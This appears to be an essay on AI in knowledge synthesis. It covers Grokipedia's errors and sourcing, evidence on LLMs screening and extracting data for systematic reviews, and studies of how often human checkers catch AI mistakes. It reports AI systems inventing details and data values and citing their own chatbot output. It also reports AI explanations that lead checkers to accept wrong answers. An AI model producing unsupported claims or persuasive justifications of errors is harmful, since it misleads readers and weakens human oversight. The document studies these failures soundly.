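Wikipedia ought to do well on its own list, because its editors use the list to choose sources. It also does well on the outside scores, which are a fairer test. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the citations in either encyclopedia.

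The percentages also don't show how many more citations Grokipedia has. For every 100 citations on Wikipedia, Grokipedia has almost 200. About 15 of those are to "generally reliable" sources, compared with Wikipedia's 13, and about 11 are to "generally unreliable" ones, compared with 3. Grok has kept the good sources but added many others, including 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

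### 32 errors in one biography

An article can cite many sources and still be wrong. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed a sample of articles soon after Grokipedia launched and found that Grok's additions to Wikipedia's text cited sources that didn't support them, cited no sources, or made misleading or opinionated claims. Grokipedia's page on the Canadian singer Feist matched Wikipedia's except for an added line saying that her father had died in May 2021, which cited an article from 2017.

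Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's article about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or roughly one every 175 words. The article was labeled "fact-checked by Grok" and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. Adair gave up counting the mistakes in a second Grokipedia article, which merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002 and described 19 years in the minor leagues followed by a Pulitzer Prize.

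Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. A check for invented details alone would have missed the other 25. When Grokipedia launched, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies in its entry on him to bad sources, which Grok had repeated without the judgment a person would use when sources conflict.

Adair checked one biography, and a person may find faults in an article about himself that nobody else would notice. But the count is from November 2026, after updates had resumed, so problems in the first version can't account for all of it.

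### The model's mistakes and the owner's choices

Other AI systems make some of the same mistakes as Grok. The student articles that Wiki Education audited also cited real sources for claims those sources didn't contain, and Grok had no obvious part in writing them. Unsupported claims, invented details and fluent repetition of a bad source are therefore mostly faults of AI writing in general. A company can reduce these faults, since the gene articles that a program wrote from retrieved passages had fewer unsupported claims than Wikipedia's. xAI published its first 885,279 articles despite these faults.

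xAI is largely responsible for Grokipedia's choice of sources. Wikipedia's blacklist is public, and a simple program could reject any citation to a source on it. xAI could also have blocked citations of Grok's own output. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations between X users and Grok, by searching for one piece of text in the web address, and a filter could have used the same search. In one conversation, a user asked for "some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok provided it and, at the end, called some of it speculative. Grokipedia, which Grok also writes, then cited the conversation in its article on Verhofstadt, making the sourcing circular. xAI does seem to have restricted citations of Wikipedia, since Grokipedia hardly ever cites it and some pages contain the stray words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki".

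It is harder to tell who or what is responsible for Grokipedia's political slant. Grok rewrote articles on controversial subjects more freely than others, and 93 per cent of the controversial ones had no adaptation notice, compared with 44 per cent of all articles. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States opens with the history of the press, while Grokipedia's opens with a "left-liberal slant" in mainstream news. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI's instructions played a part, but they read only a few such articles and couldn't see the instructions. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had altered Grok's responses case by case. The analysis was about the chatbot, though, and CJR considers it unclear how much Musk can influence Grokipedia's decisions. But Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that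 Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

The freeze, the lost feed and the relabelled log have little to do with what an LLM can do, because any company could let a queue pile up or break its own records. On Wikipedia, though, no single company decides whether editing continues. If its bots stop, as ClueBot NG did in 2011, people continue the work more slowly, but Grokipedia had nobody to do that.

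xAI could have employed human reviewers. Checking every article at launch for just ten minutes would have taken about 148,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work for one person. Handling readers' suggestions takes far less time. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, people made roughly 3,600 suggestions a week before the freeze, enough to occupy about 16 full-time employees at ten minutes each. The 216 a week that still arrived afterwards would have kept one person busy. The whole site would need more reviewers, and disputed biographies take longer than ten minutes, but xAI could have offered human appeals at least to living people who say that an article about them is false.

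### What Wikipedia could take from it

Despite the 32 errors, Adair thinks that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. The Wikipedia article about him is accurate, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays more important ones and includes no criticism of his work. Grok searched obscure parts of the web and found context that Wikipedia lacked. Adair argues that AI could also help balance one-sided articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis note that Wikipedia covers the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David in a single long sentence listing films, whereas Grokipedia has a readable summary and a table of roles.

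The case is strongest if editors treat the AI text as a list of leads. An editor could skim the 5,600 words on Adair, pick out the three or four facts that Wikipedia needs, and check only those against their sources. Most of the 32 errors would never need correcting because nobody would copy them. Wiki Education's students likewise found AI useful for spotting gaps. Under Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy, someone other than Adair would still have to decide how much space the criticism of Adair deserves.

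## Which parts of a literature review can AI do as well as people?

xAI gave Grok every editorial job at once, so Grokipedia's mistakes don't show which jobs an AI system does well. Systematic reviews are better for finding out, because reviewers work in separate steps and record what they decided at each one. A researcher can rerun a single step with an LLM and compare the answers. But people also make mistakes at every step, and those mistakes set the standard that an LLM has to meet.

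### How often people get it wrong

The clearest figures on human screening come from a 2020 trial on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where people sort research records. The trial randomly gave each of 280 participants 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic, and compared their decisions with two published reviews. One person working alone missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies. Two people missed 2.5 per cent but let through more irrelevant records, lowering specificity from 79.2 to 68.7 per cent, presumably because a record stayed in if either person chose to include it.

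If two screeners each miss 13.4 per cent of relevant studies and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same study 1.8 per cent of the time. The real figure is close to that, so a second screener catches most of what the first one misses, though a few abstracts seem to mislead nearly everybody.

Estimates of extraction errors vary much more, partly because researchers count different things. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (2017), Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper found only six studies of the subject. In one, a statistician found errors in half of the reviews checked. In another, the error rate ranged from 8 to 42 per cent, depending on the review and the outcome. In *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (2026), Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner use a figure of around 15 per cent of extracted items and consider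 most of these errors minor, such as rounding mistakes.

Only one of the six studies compared ways of extracting data. When one person extracted and a second checked, they made 21.7 per cent more errors than two people who extracted independently, but finished 49 minutes sooner on average. The extra errors hardly affected the conclusions. In six meta-analyses, which average the results of several trials, neither method's results differed significantly from the reference.

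Experience made little difference to error rates. People who had done 50 or fewer extractions got 24.3 per cent of items wrong, compared with 25.4 per cent for people who had done more than 300, although the beginners took longer. But *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* reports pilot data in which less experienced people made more errors. It also reports that errors were most common in numerical results, which a meta-analysis depends on.

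### Searching

The case for AI is weakest for searching. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online summary of research on AI search tools, concludes that a search with the AI research assistant Elicit returns a higher proportion of relevant papers than a review's own search, but finds fewer relevant papers overall. Elicit's results have also changed when researchers repeated a search.

An AI search that misses some trials may still work very well for a doctor who wants five good papers on Drug X, but it is a bad choice for a reviewer, who will never see the trials it missed. Its results also change from one search to the next, which is a problem because other people need to be able to repeat a review's search. In guidance published in March 2026, Cochrane accepts AI search agents for getting an early sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. It is more favorable toward simple programs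 that count the words in relevant papers and suggest search terms.

Most of the impressive results for AI therefore come from work that starts after somebody else has done the search, and even an LLM that screens perfectly will miss any trial that the search didn't find.

### Screening

The strongest results in screening come from otto-SR, a program that Christian Cao's team at the University of Toronto introduced in June 2025. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents it as a way to automate a review from the initial search to the analysis. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had still not released the program in 2026, so outsiders can't easily repeat its tests.

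A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test of Otto-SR's screening on 32,357 records from five published reviews. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7 per cent and a specificity of 97.9 per cent. Human reviewers had almost the same specificity, 98.1 per cent, but a sensitivity of 81.7 per cent.

Those people were graduate-level researchers, and Cao describes their method in a May 2026 conference abstract as a traditional "dual human" workflow. They seem to have done much worse than the pairs on Cochrane Crowd. The table below applies both tests' results to the invented search for Drug X trials, with 50 relevant records and 950 irrelevant ones.

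| | Relevant studies lost | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
| One person on Cochrane Crowd | 7 | 198 |
| Two people on Cochrane Crowd | 1 | 297 |
| Otto-SR's human competitors | 9 | 18 |
| Otto-SR | 2 | 20 |

The graduate researchers missed more studies, but they also kept far fewer irrelevant records. They may have been stricter, or they may have screened at a later stage, when reviewers have the full papers. A cautious pair can do better than 81.7 per cent if somebody is willing to read another 280 papers. Otto-SR was about as strict as its human competitors but missed far fewer studies. That would save a review team a lot of reading.

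Cao's team counted a decision as correct if it matched what the original reviewers decided after reading the full papers. If those reviewers had wrongly rejected a study and otto-SR kept it, otto-SR was counted wrong. Such errors could have made either otto-SR or the people it was compared with look worse than they were. The team was also testing its own program, and nobody else has confirmed the result.

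Tests of ordinary LLMs have had mixed results. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, the best combination of model and instructions found every relevant study, while the best human found 77.5 per cent. On 119,695 records from realistic searches, the top combinations from the first test found between 75.6 and 100 per cent of the relevant studies.

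Precision, the share of kept records that are relevant, fell to between 0.4 and 9.6 per cent. At the low end, a reviewer would have to read 250 papers to find one relevant study. Precision fell for the same models because real searches return so much irrelevant material that wrongly keeping even a small share of it leaves far more irrelevant papers than relevant ones. Results from balanced test sets can therefore make screening look much easier than it is.

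*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites individual studies in which LLMs had sensitivities of 96 to 100 per cent, but also a meta-analysis of 15 LLM screening models that put the figure at 81 per cent, with a margin of error from 62 to 92. A review team that reads only the studies with the highest figures will expect too much of LLM screening.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight new models with seven older ones in October 2026 and found only a small improvement. The average score rose from 0.347 to 0.365. The score counts both kinds of error, with 0 being no better than guessing and 1 being perfect. For comparison, the invented Drug X screener, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, would score about 0.50.

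Scores depended more on the review than on the model, and the models mostly agreed with each other, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the material. Some reviews have criteria that nobody can apply from a title and abstract, such as a requirement about how a study analysed its data. But when Huotala and colleagues rewrote unclear criteria, the results improved only slightly. The answer key may also be part of the problem, since no model can score 1 if the original reviewers made mistakes. Software engineering may also be harder to screen than medicine, where abstracts often follow a set structure.

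Current models' performance also varies in medicine. Huotala and colleagues summarise a 2026 test by Behrouzian and colleagues in which GPT-5.1's sensitivity on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews ranged from 32 to 72 per cent. Both GPT-5.1 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when they had to exclude doubtful papers instead of marking them "unsure". In another 2026 study in the same summary, Qiu and colleagues tuned their system on 1,000 abstracts, and it then reached 100 per cent sensitivity, with specificity between 85.6 and 93 per cent.

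How a team sets up the model may therefore matter more than how new it is. Models also differ in the mistakes they make. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at finding every relevant study, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were better at rejecting irrelevant ones. A team could test the models on a few hundred records that people have already screened to see which suits its review.

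A well-tuned LLM can probably screen abstracts as well as one person, and sometimes as well as two. But a team can't assume this for a new review, because the same model may find every relevant study in one review and miss a quarter in another.

### Data extraction

Otto-SR was also more accurate than people at extracting data, at 93.1 per cent against 79.7 per cent. The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. The team took more care over the answer key this time. They started with the data that the original reviewers had extracted, and adjudicators then decided the correct answers without knowing where each answer came from.

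The human score looks low, but it is in line with the error rates of around 25 per cent in the study of experience. That study also makes it less likely that the graduate researchers did badly because they were beginners. But human-only extraction was more accurate, at 89.0 per cent, in a trial by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*.

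This trial is the best evidence on how AI extraction works in practice, because it took place within six ongoing systematic reviews. For each of 63 studies, one group of people extracted the data in the usual way, while another group had the LLM Claude extract the data and a person check its work. The teams used three successive versions of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet). Adjudicators compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the answer key as "enhanced human data extraction".

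| | Claude plus a human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Recorded items that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Claude and its checkers saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would come to about 43 hours over 63 studies. They were also slightly more accurate, although the difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The trial covered 9,341 items, or about 148 per study, and each method made roughly four major errors per study. Matching people's accuracy is useful for a busy team, but the data still contain errors.

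Most of the errors were omissions. When either method recorded a figure, it was almost always right. The two methods agreed on 77.2 per cent of items and disagreed on 22.8 per cent. With error rates of 9 and 11 per cent, they would disagree on about 20 per cent if they never made the same mistake. Their mistakes can therefore hardly have overlapped, unless the answer key also missed the errors they shared. A team might catch most of both sets of errors by having a person and an LLM extract data separately, then looking into every disagreement. The trial didn't test this approach, which would use up some of the time saved.

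The trial doesn't show how well Claude would have done without a checker, or how many of its errors the checkers caught. Gartlehner and colleagues also found time hard to track and had to judge for themselves which errors were major.

### Which data are hardest to extract?

Other tests are less encouraging and show more clearly where LLMs go wrong. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested Elicit and GPT-4o in July 2024 on 30 articles from three reviews. Each tool had to report each article's study design, population and results on the review's main outcome. Both scored about 90 per cent overall, but under 81 per cent on the main outcome. Answers with one missing data point still counted as correct. Without that allowance, Elicit got the main outcome fully right in 22 of the 30 articles and GPT-4o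 in 21.

Five of the 180 answers contained values that appeared nowhere in the article. Giving a model the right paper probably makes it less likely to invent data, but doesn't prevent it.

In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) compared Elicit with human extractors in August and September 2024 because the only figures on its accuracy came from its developers. Elicit gave more detail about study design than the human extractors did for all 20 randomised trials, but for 19 of them it left out information about treatment effects that the humans had recorded. Its answers were wrong or different in only 4.3 per cent of cases overall, so its main fault was omission. Some of the differences in detail may have been a matter of taste, since people also disagree about how much detail a summary needs. At the time, Elicit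 couldn't read figures such as flowcharts, and it has since improved at extracting data from tables.

The most recent weak result comes from health economics. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used the commercial platform Nested Knowledge to redo a review of what advanced pancreatic cancer costs patients and health services. The platform extracted data with an average accuracy of 72.93 per cent and got no study's data entirely right. A quarter of the cost figures it extracted were wrong, the highest error rate for any kind of data. The team published the paper in August 2026 but had presented results from the project in 2025, so the software was older than the publication date suggests.

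The newest models tested did better, but not on everything. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of children who needed a second operation on a knee ligament. Each model filled in 384 fields in about half an hour or less, and together they cost $3.22. Both were fully correct in 82 per cent of the fields.

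| Test | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, July 2024 (Helms Andersen and colleagues) | Study design, 100% | Main outcome, 77% |
| GPT-4o, July 2024 (Helms Andersen and colleagues) | Study design, 97% | Main outcome, 80% |
| Nested Knowledge (Wang-Silvanto and colleagues) | Use of health services, 84% | Study characteristics, 63% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both correct (Vivekanantha and colleagues) | Study characteristics, 100% | Second operation, 69% |

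The "study characteristics" category ranked highest in one test and lowest in another, so a category's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. In the knee studies, it consisted of the first author, year, journal, study design and level of evidence, most of which anyone can read on the first page. Cost studies are less uniform, and a reader may have to work out what kind of study each one is.

Each step needed to find an answer is a point where the model, or a person, can go wrong. The year of the Drug X trial appears once, in a standard form. To extract the trial's main result, the model has to pick the right table, outcome and time point, then copy the numbers for both groups. For a cost figure, it may also have to identify the currency and price year, and choose between the cost per patient and the cost per month. Describing a second operation also takes many steps, because surgeons report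 different details in different places, and an answer that leaves one out is incomplete.

*SciLitBench* (September 2026), a set of tests, shows that AI does much better at some parts of a review than others. Accuracy was 97 per cent for a paper's publication year, but for its computational approach, the overlap between the model's list and the human list was only 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. These measures are different, and matching a list is harder than matching a year, but the strongest models also recovered only a quarter of the limitations that human readers had marked.

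Using two LLMs solves the problem less well than one might expect. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1 per cent of fields, but the categories in their results add up to only 88.3 per cent. By those counts, the two models usually failed together, with Gemini falling short in 45 of the 56 fields where GPT-5.2 did. In contrast, two people seldom miss the same relevant study, and Claude and the human extractors seldom made the same mistake.

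Some of the failures were trivial, such as giving an average without its range. The papers may also have been unclear, or the answer key may have been wrong. Two medical students and a surgical trainee made the key, and the trainee then graded the models' answers knowing which model had produced each one. Still, a team that has one LLM check another shouldn't treat the two as independent opinions.

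### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

Cao's team also ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database. It processed 146,276 records and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded very few, apparently none in about nine of the 12 reviews. With the new data, two results became statistically significant and one lost significance.

Cao's conference abstract says that otto-SR reproduced and updated the reviews in two days, and calls its performance "superhuman". It doesn't mention that people checked the work. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the meta-analyses used otto-SR's data only after two people had reviewed every discrepancy. The three changed results therefore show what otto-SR and two human reviewers can do together. The two days probably don't include the reviewers' time.

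Checking discrepancies is a sensible use of that time, but it can't catch every error. If otto-SR and the original authors both rejected an eligible study, there was no discrepancy to review. The original authors also didn't necessarily overlook all 50 of the extra studies. The team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the studies may have come out after the original searches.

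Cao equates the two days with about 12 years of human work, or one year for each review. That seems too high. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites an estimate of 0.9 minutes for one person to screen one abstract. At that speed, having two people screen each of the 146,276 records would take about 4,400 hours in total, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Reading full papers and extracting data would add to that. But a year's work on a review also includes writing the protocol, designing the search and interpreting the results, which otto-SR didn't do here. Even so, saving two or three years of tedious work is a considerable achievement, and many reviews go out of date because nobody has time to redo them.

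### Risk of bias

Results on how well AI assesses risk of bias look contradictory. Cao's team had otto-SR assess 345 studies from 12 reviews and measured its agreement with the answer key using Gwet's AC2, which allows for agreement by chance and can give partial credit for near misses. On this scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 on randomised trials, 0.95 on observational studies and 0.74 on studies of diagnostic tests. Scores can be high when most studies get the same rating, so 0.98 doesn't mean that otto-SR would be right about 98 per cent of the unusual cases.

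GPT-4o did much worse on some questions than on others. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* describes a test on 12 Cochrane reviews of drug treatments. The model was 87.3 per cent accurate in judging how a trial had produced its random sequence, but only 41.8 per cent accurate in judging selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others.

If the Drug X paper says that a computer generated the random list, that sentence answers the first question. But the evidence for selective reporting is usually missing from the paper. A reviewer has to find the trial's protocol or its entry in a public register, see which outcomes the researchers planned to measure, notice that one is missing from the paper, and judge whether there was an innocent reason. Even a model that reads well can't do this with only the paper.

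People don't always agree about selective reporting either, so part of GPT-4o's low score may reflect the judgments in the original reviews. Otto-SR's team used an adjudicated answer key and a different scoring method, so the two results are hard to compare. The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes that general-purpose LLMs haven't been shown to be capable of making these judgments alone, and that combining them with people helps much more on simple checklists than on questions that depend on context.

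An LLM could reasonably collect the passages on how a trial randomised its patients and blinded them to their treatment, so a person would have less to read before judging the risk of bias. But somebody has to supply the trial's protocol before the LLM can help check for selective reporting.

### Interpretation

No LLM in these tests had to decide what a whole review means. The three results that changed in otto-SR's Cochrane reviews show why that is a separate task. A program can calculate that a result has become statistically significant, but somebody still has to weigh the new trials and decide whether the effect is large enough to matter to a patient.

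LLMs' weak results on limitations in *SciLitBench* are worrying. If an LLM's summary of the Drug X trial doesn't mention that the trial enrolled only people with frequent attacks, an editor may not realise that anything is missing, and would then probably overstate what the trial found.

Some reviewers already use AI in almost every step but draw the conclusions themselves. In *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, the author discloses using Claude Opus 4.8 to remove duplicates, prioritize records, check screening and extraction decisions against the papers, calculate the statistics and help draft the text. The author made the final decisions on eligibility, data and risk of bias, and wrote that the model "did not generate the scientific conclusions".

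This reverses the roles in the Gartlehner trial, where Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. It's a sensible arrangement for someone working alone, who would otherwise have no second reader. But drafting is hard to separate from interpretation. Whoever drafts the sentence "Drug X probably prevents migraine attacks" has already chosen "probably" over "may", and the author has to notice that choice to reconsider it.

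### Cochrane's own test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers testing their own programs, or from small studies of software that companies have since updated. Cochrane is running a study that should avoid both problems. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which comes from drug trials that test several treatments against one control group. The study compares AI tools with independent double review, and researchers can drop a tool that does badly and add a new one without starting again.

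Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions for a study that will randomly assign them to updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. The study will test them on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, with and without human help, but not on searching or interpretation. Researchers will run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the answers change. They will also trace whether errors affect the meta-analyses and the certainty ratings, which most earlier studies didn't do.

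Gartlehner, who presented the plans in April 2026, disclosed that one of his employers, RTI International, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He has no personal financial interest in the company. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, and the University for Continuing Education Krems gives the project's end date as 30 November, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

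The study's pass marks are strict. The researchers based the sensitivity marks on a survey of what people expect from AI tools, and a tool fails at data extraction if its sensitivity is below 90 per cent. In the Gartlehner trial, Claude with human checkers reached 89.4 per cent and people working without AI reached 86.5 per cent, so both groups would have failed.

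## Do people catch AI's errors, and do machine checks help them?

In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, Claude extracted data and people checked it, but the results don't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught. To measure that, a researcher has to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

### Catching planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task much like data extraction. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that LLMs make with such tables. People caught 82 per cent of the figures with a slip such as a confused digit, and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year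 or emissions category. They caught only 31 per cent of the figures that broke the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Someone who checked the Drug X article the same way would probably notice "52 per cent" where the paper has 25, but might well miss that the trial enrolled only people with frequent attacks.

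Each person's score came from the last seven tables, and the average score was about two thirds. Four of those seven figures were wrong, so a person who rejected every figure without reading it would have scored 57 per cent.

Doctors did no better on a task close to their daily work. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90 per cent called the drafts trustworthy. The experiment was a simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real patient will read the reply.

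*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to knowledge synthesis. PhD-level specialists posed questions in their own fields, AI systems wrote research reports on those questions, and the specialists then checked claims from the reports. Among these claims the researchers hid 143 that they already knew to be supported or unsupported, and 120 of them were unsupported. A planted error could be a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

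The specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, but a specialist who doubted every claim would have got 120 right. If any verdict other than "supported" counted as a catch, they caught between 53 and 73 per cent of the 120 false claims, depending on how many of the 23 true ones they judged correctly. Even leaving out the planted errors, 27 per cent of the claims they checked in the reports were unsupported, though the researchers had deliberately picked important and risky claims.

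Some results are better. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the drafts removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

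The audit also found six omissions. *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. But not every omission matters. When the same doctors wrote their notes by hand, they left out the same items 58 per cent of the time.

### Experience, effort and time

Experience helps people resist a wrong answer, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8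 and 45.5 per cent. A team that chose its checkers by their usual accuracy would therefore have missed how much better the experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions.

Experts also did better in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both rates are far lower than the radiologists', probably partly because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

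*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that found no bias all tested experts on realistic tasks, while five of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from people who had no reason to check properly. That may be true of online workers, but it can't explain the results for the doctors in Biro's study.

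In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Attitude predicted performance best. People who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They missed more errors than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent against 66). Having to supply a correction seems to discourage mistaken objections as well as valid ones. This could still be a disadvantage in medicine, where a missed error may do more harm than a needless query.

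The evidence on time pressure is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from conflicting earlier results that the effect may depend on the task. In Beck's experiment, time spent had almost no direct correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, slower participants caught more errors, but they also saw more errors that weren't there.

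It is also unclear how a run of good or bad answers affects a checker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this didn't change how people judged the rest. Three may be too few to change people's trust.

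A larger gap is that errors were common in most of these tests. In Beck's experiment, 57 per cent of the figures that counted were wrong, as were 22 per cent of the doctors' drafts, but the discharge audit found one invented detail in 50 drafts. A checker who has approved 49 sound drafts in a row probably reads the fiftieth less carefully than any of these participants did, and better models will make these runs of sound drafts longer.

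### What to show the checker

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of supporting material that software can show beside an AI answer to help a person check it. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to check details that an LLM, GPT-OSS:20B, had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers mixed in false ones until 30 per cent were wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search program had picked as the best match for the answer's wording. The third saw an LLM's explanation of the answer.

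| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *c* is the share of wrong answers they catch, then people judge 0.7*a* + 0.3*c* of the answers correctly and accept 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *c*). Subtracting the second share from the first leaves 0.3(2*c* − 1), which can be solved for *c*.

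Overall accuracy barely differed, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who read AI explanations accepted almost everything, so they did very well on the right answers and missed more than half of the wrong ones. Anyone who measured only speed and overall accuracy would probably have chosen the explanations.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. A model instructed to look for faults might have done better. Still, a chatbot user who asks "why is this right?" gives much the same instruction as the researchers did.

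The explanations did the most harm with answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding. For these, people who had the whole article were significantly more accurate than those who had an explanation. For simple facts such as a location, what people saw made little difference. A paragraph should therefore be enough to check the number of patients in the Drug X trial, but a checker who wants to know whether a summary of the trial is fair should open the paper.

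*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites similar findings from other fields. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who guessed before consulting an LLM still moved towards its answer, and there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the LLM alone. Seeing arguments for both possible answers helped them when the LLM was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall.

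### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

If the LLM alone is as accurate as the person and the LLM together, the person's work has not improved accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that it can reduce accuracy. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

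The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure for different tasks.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
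|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

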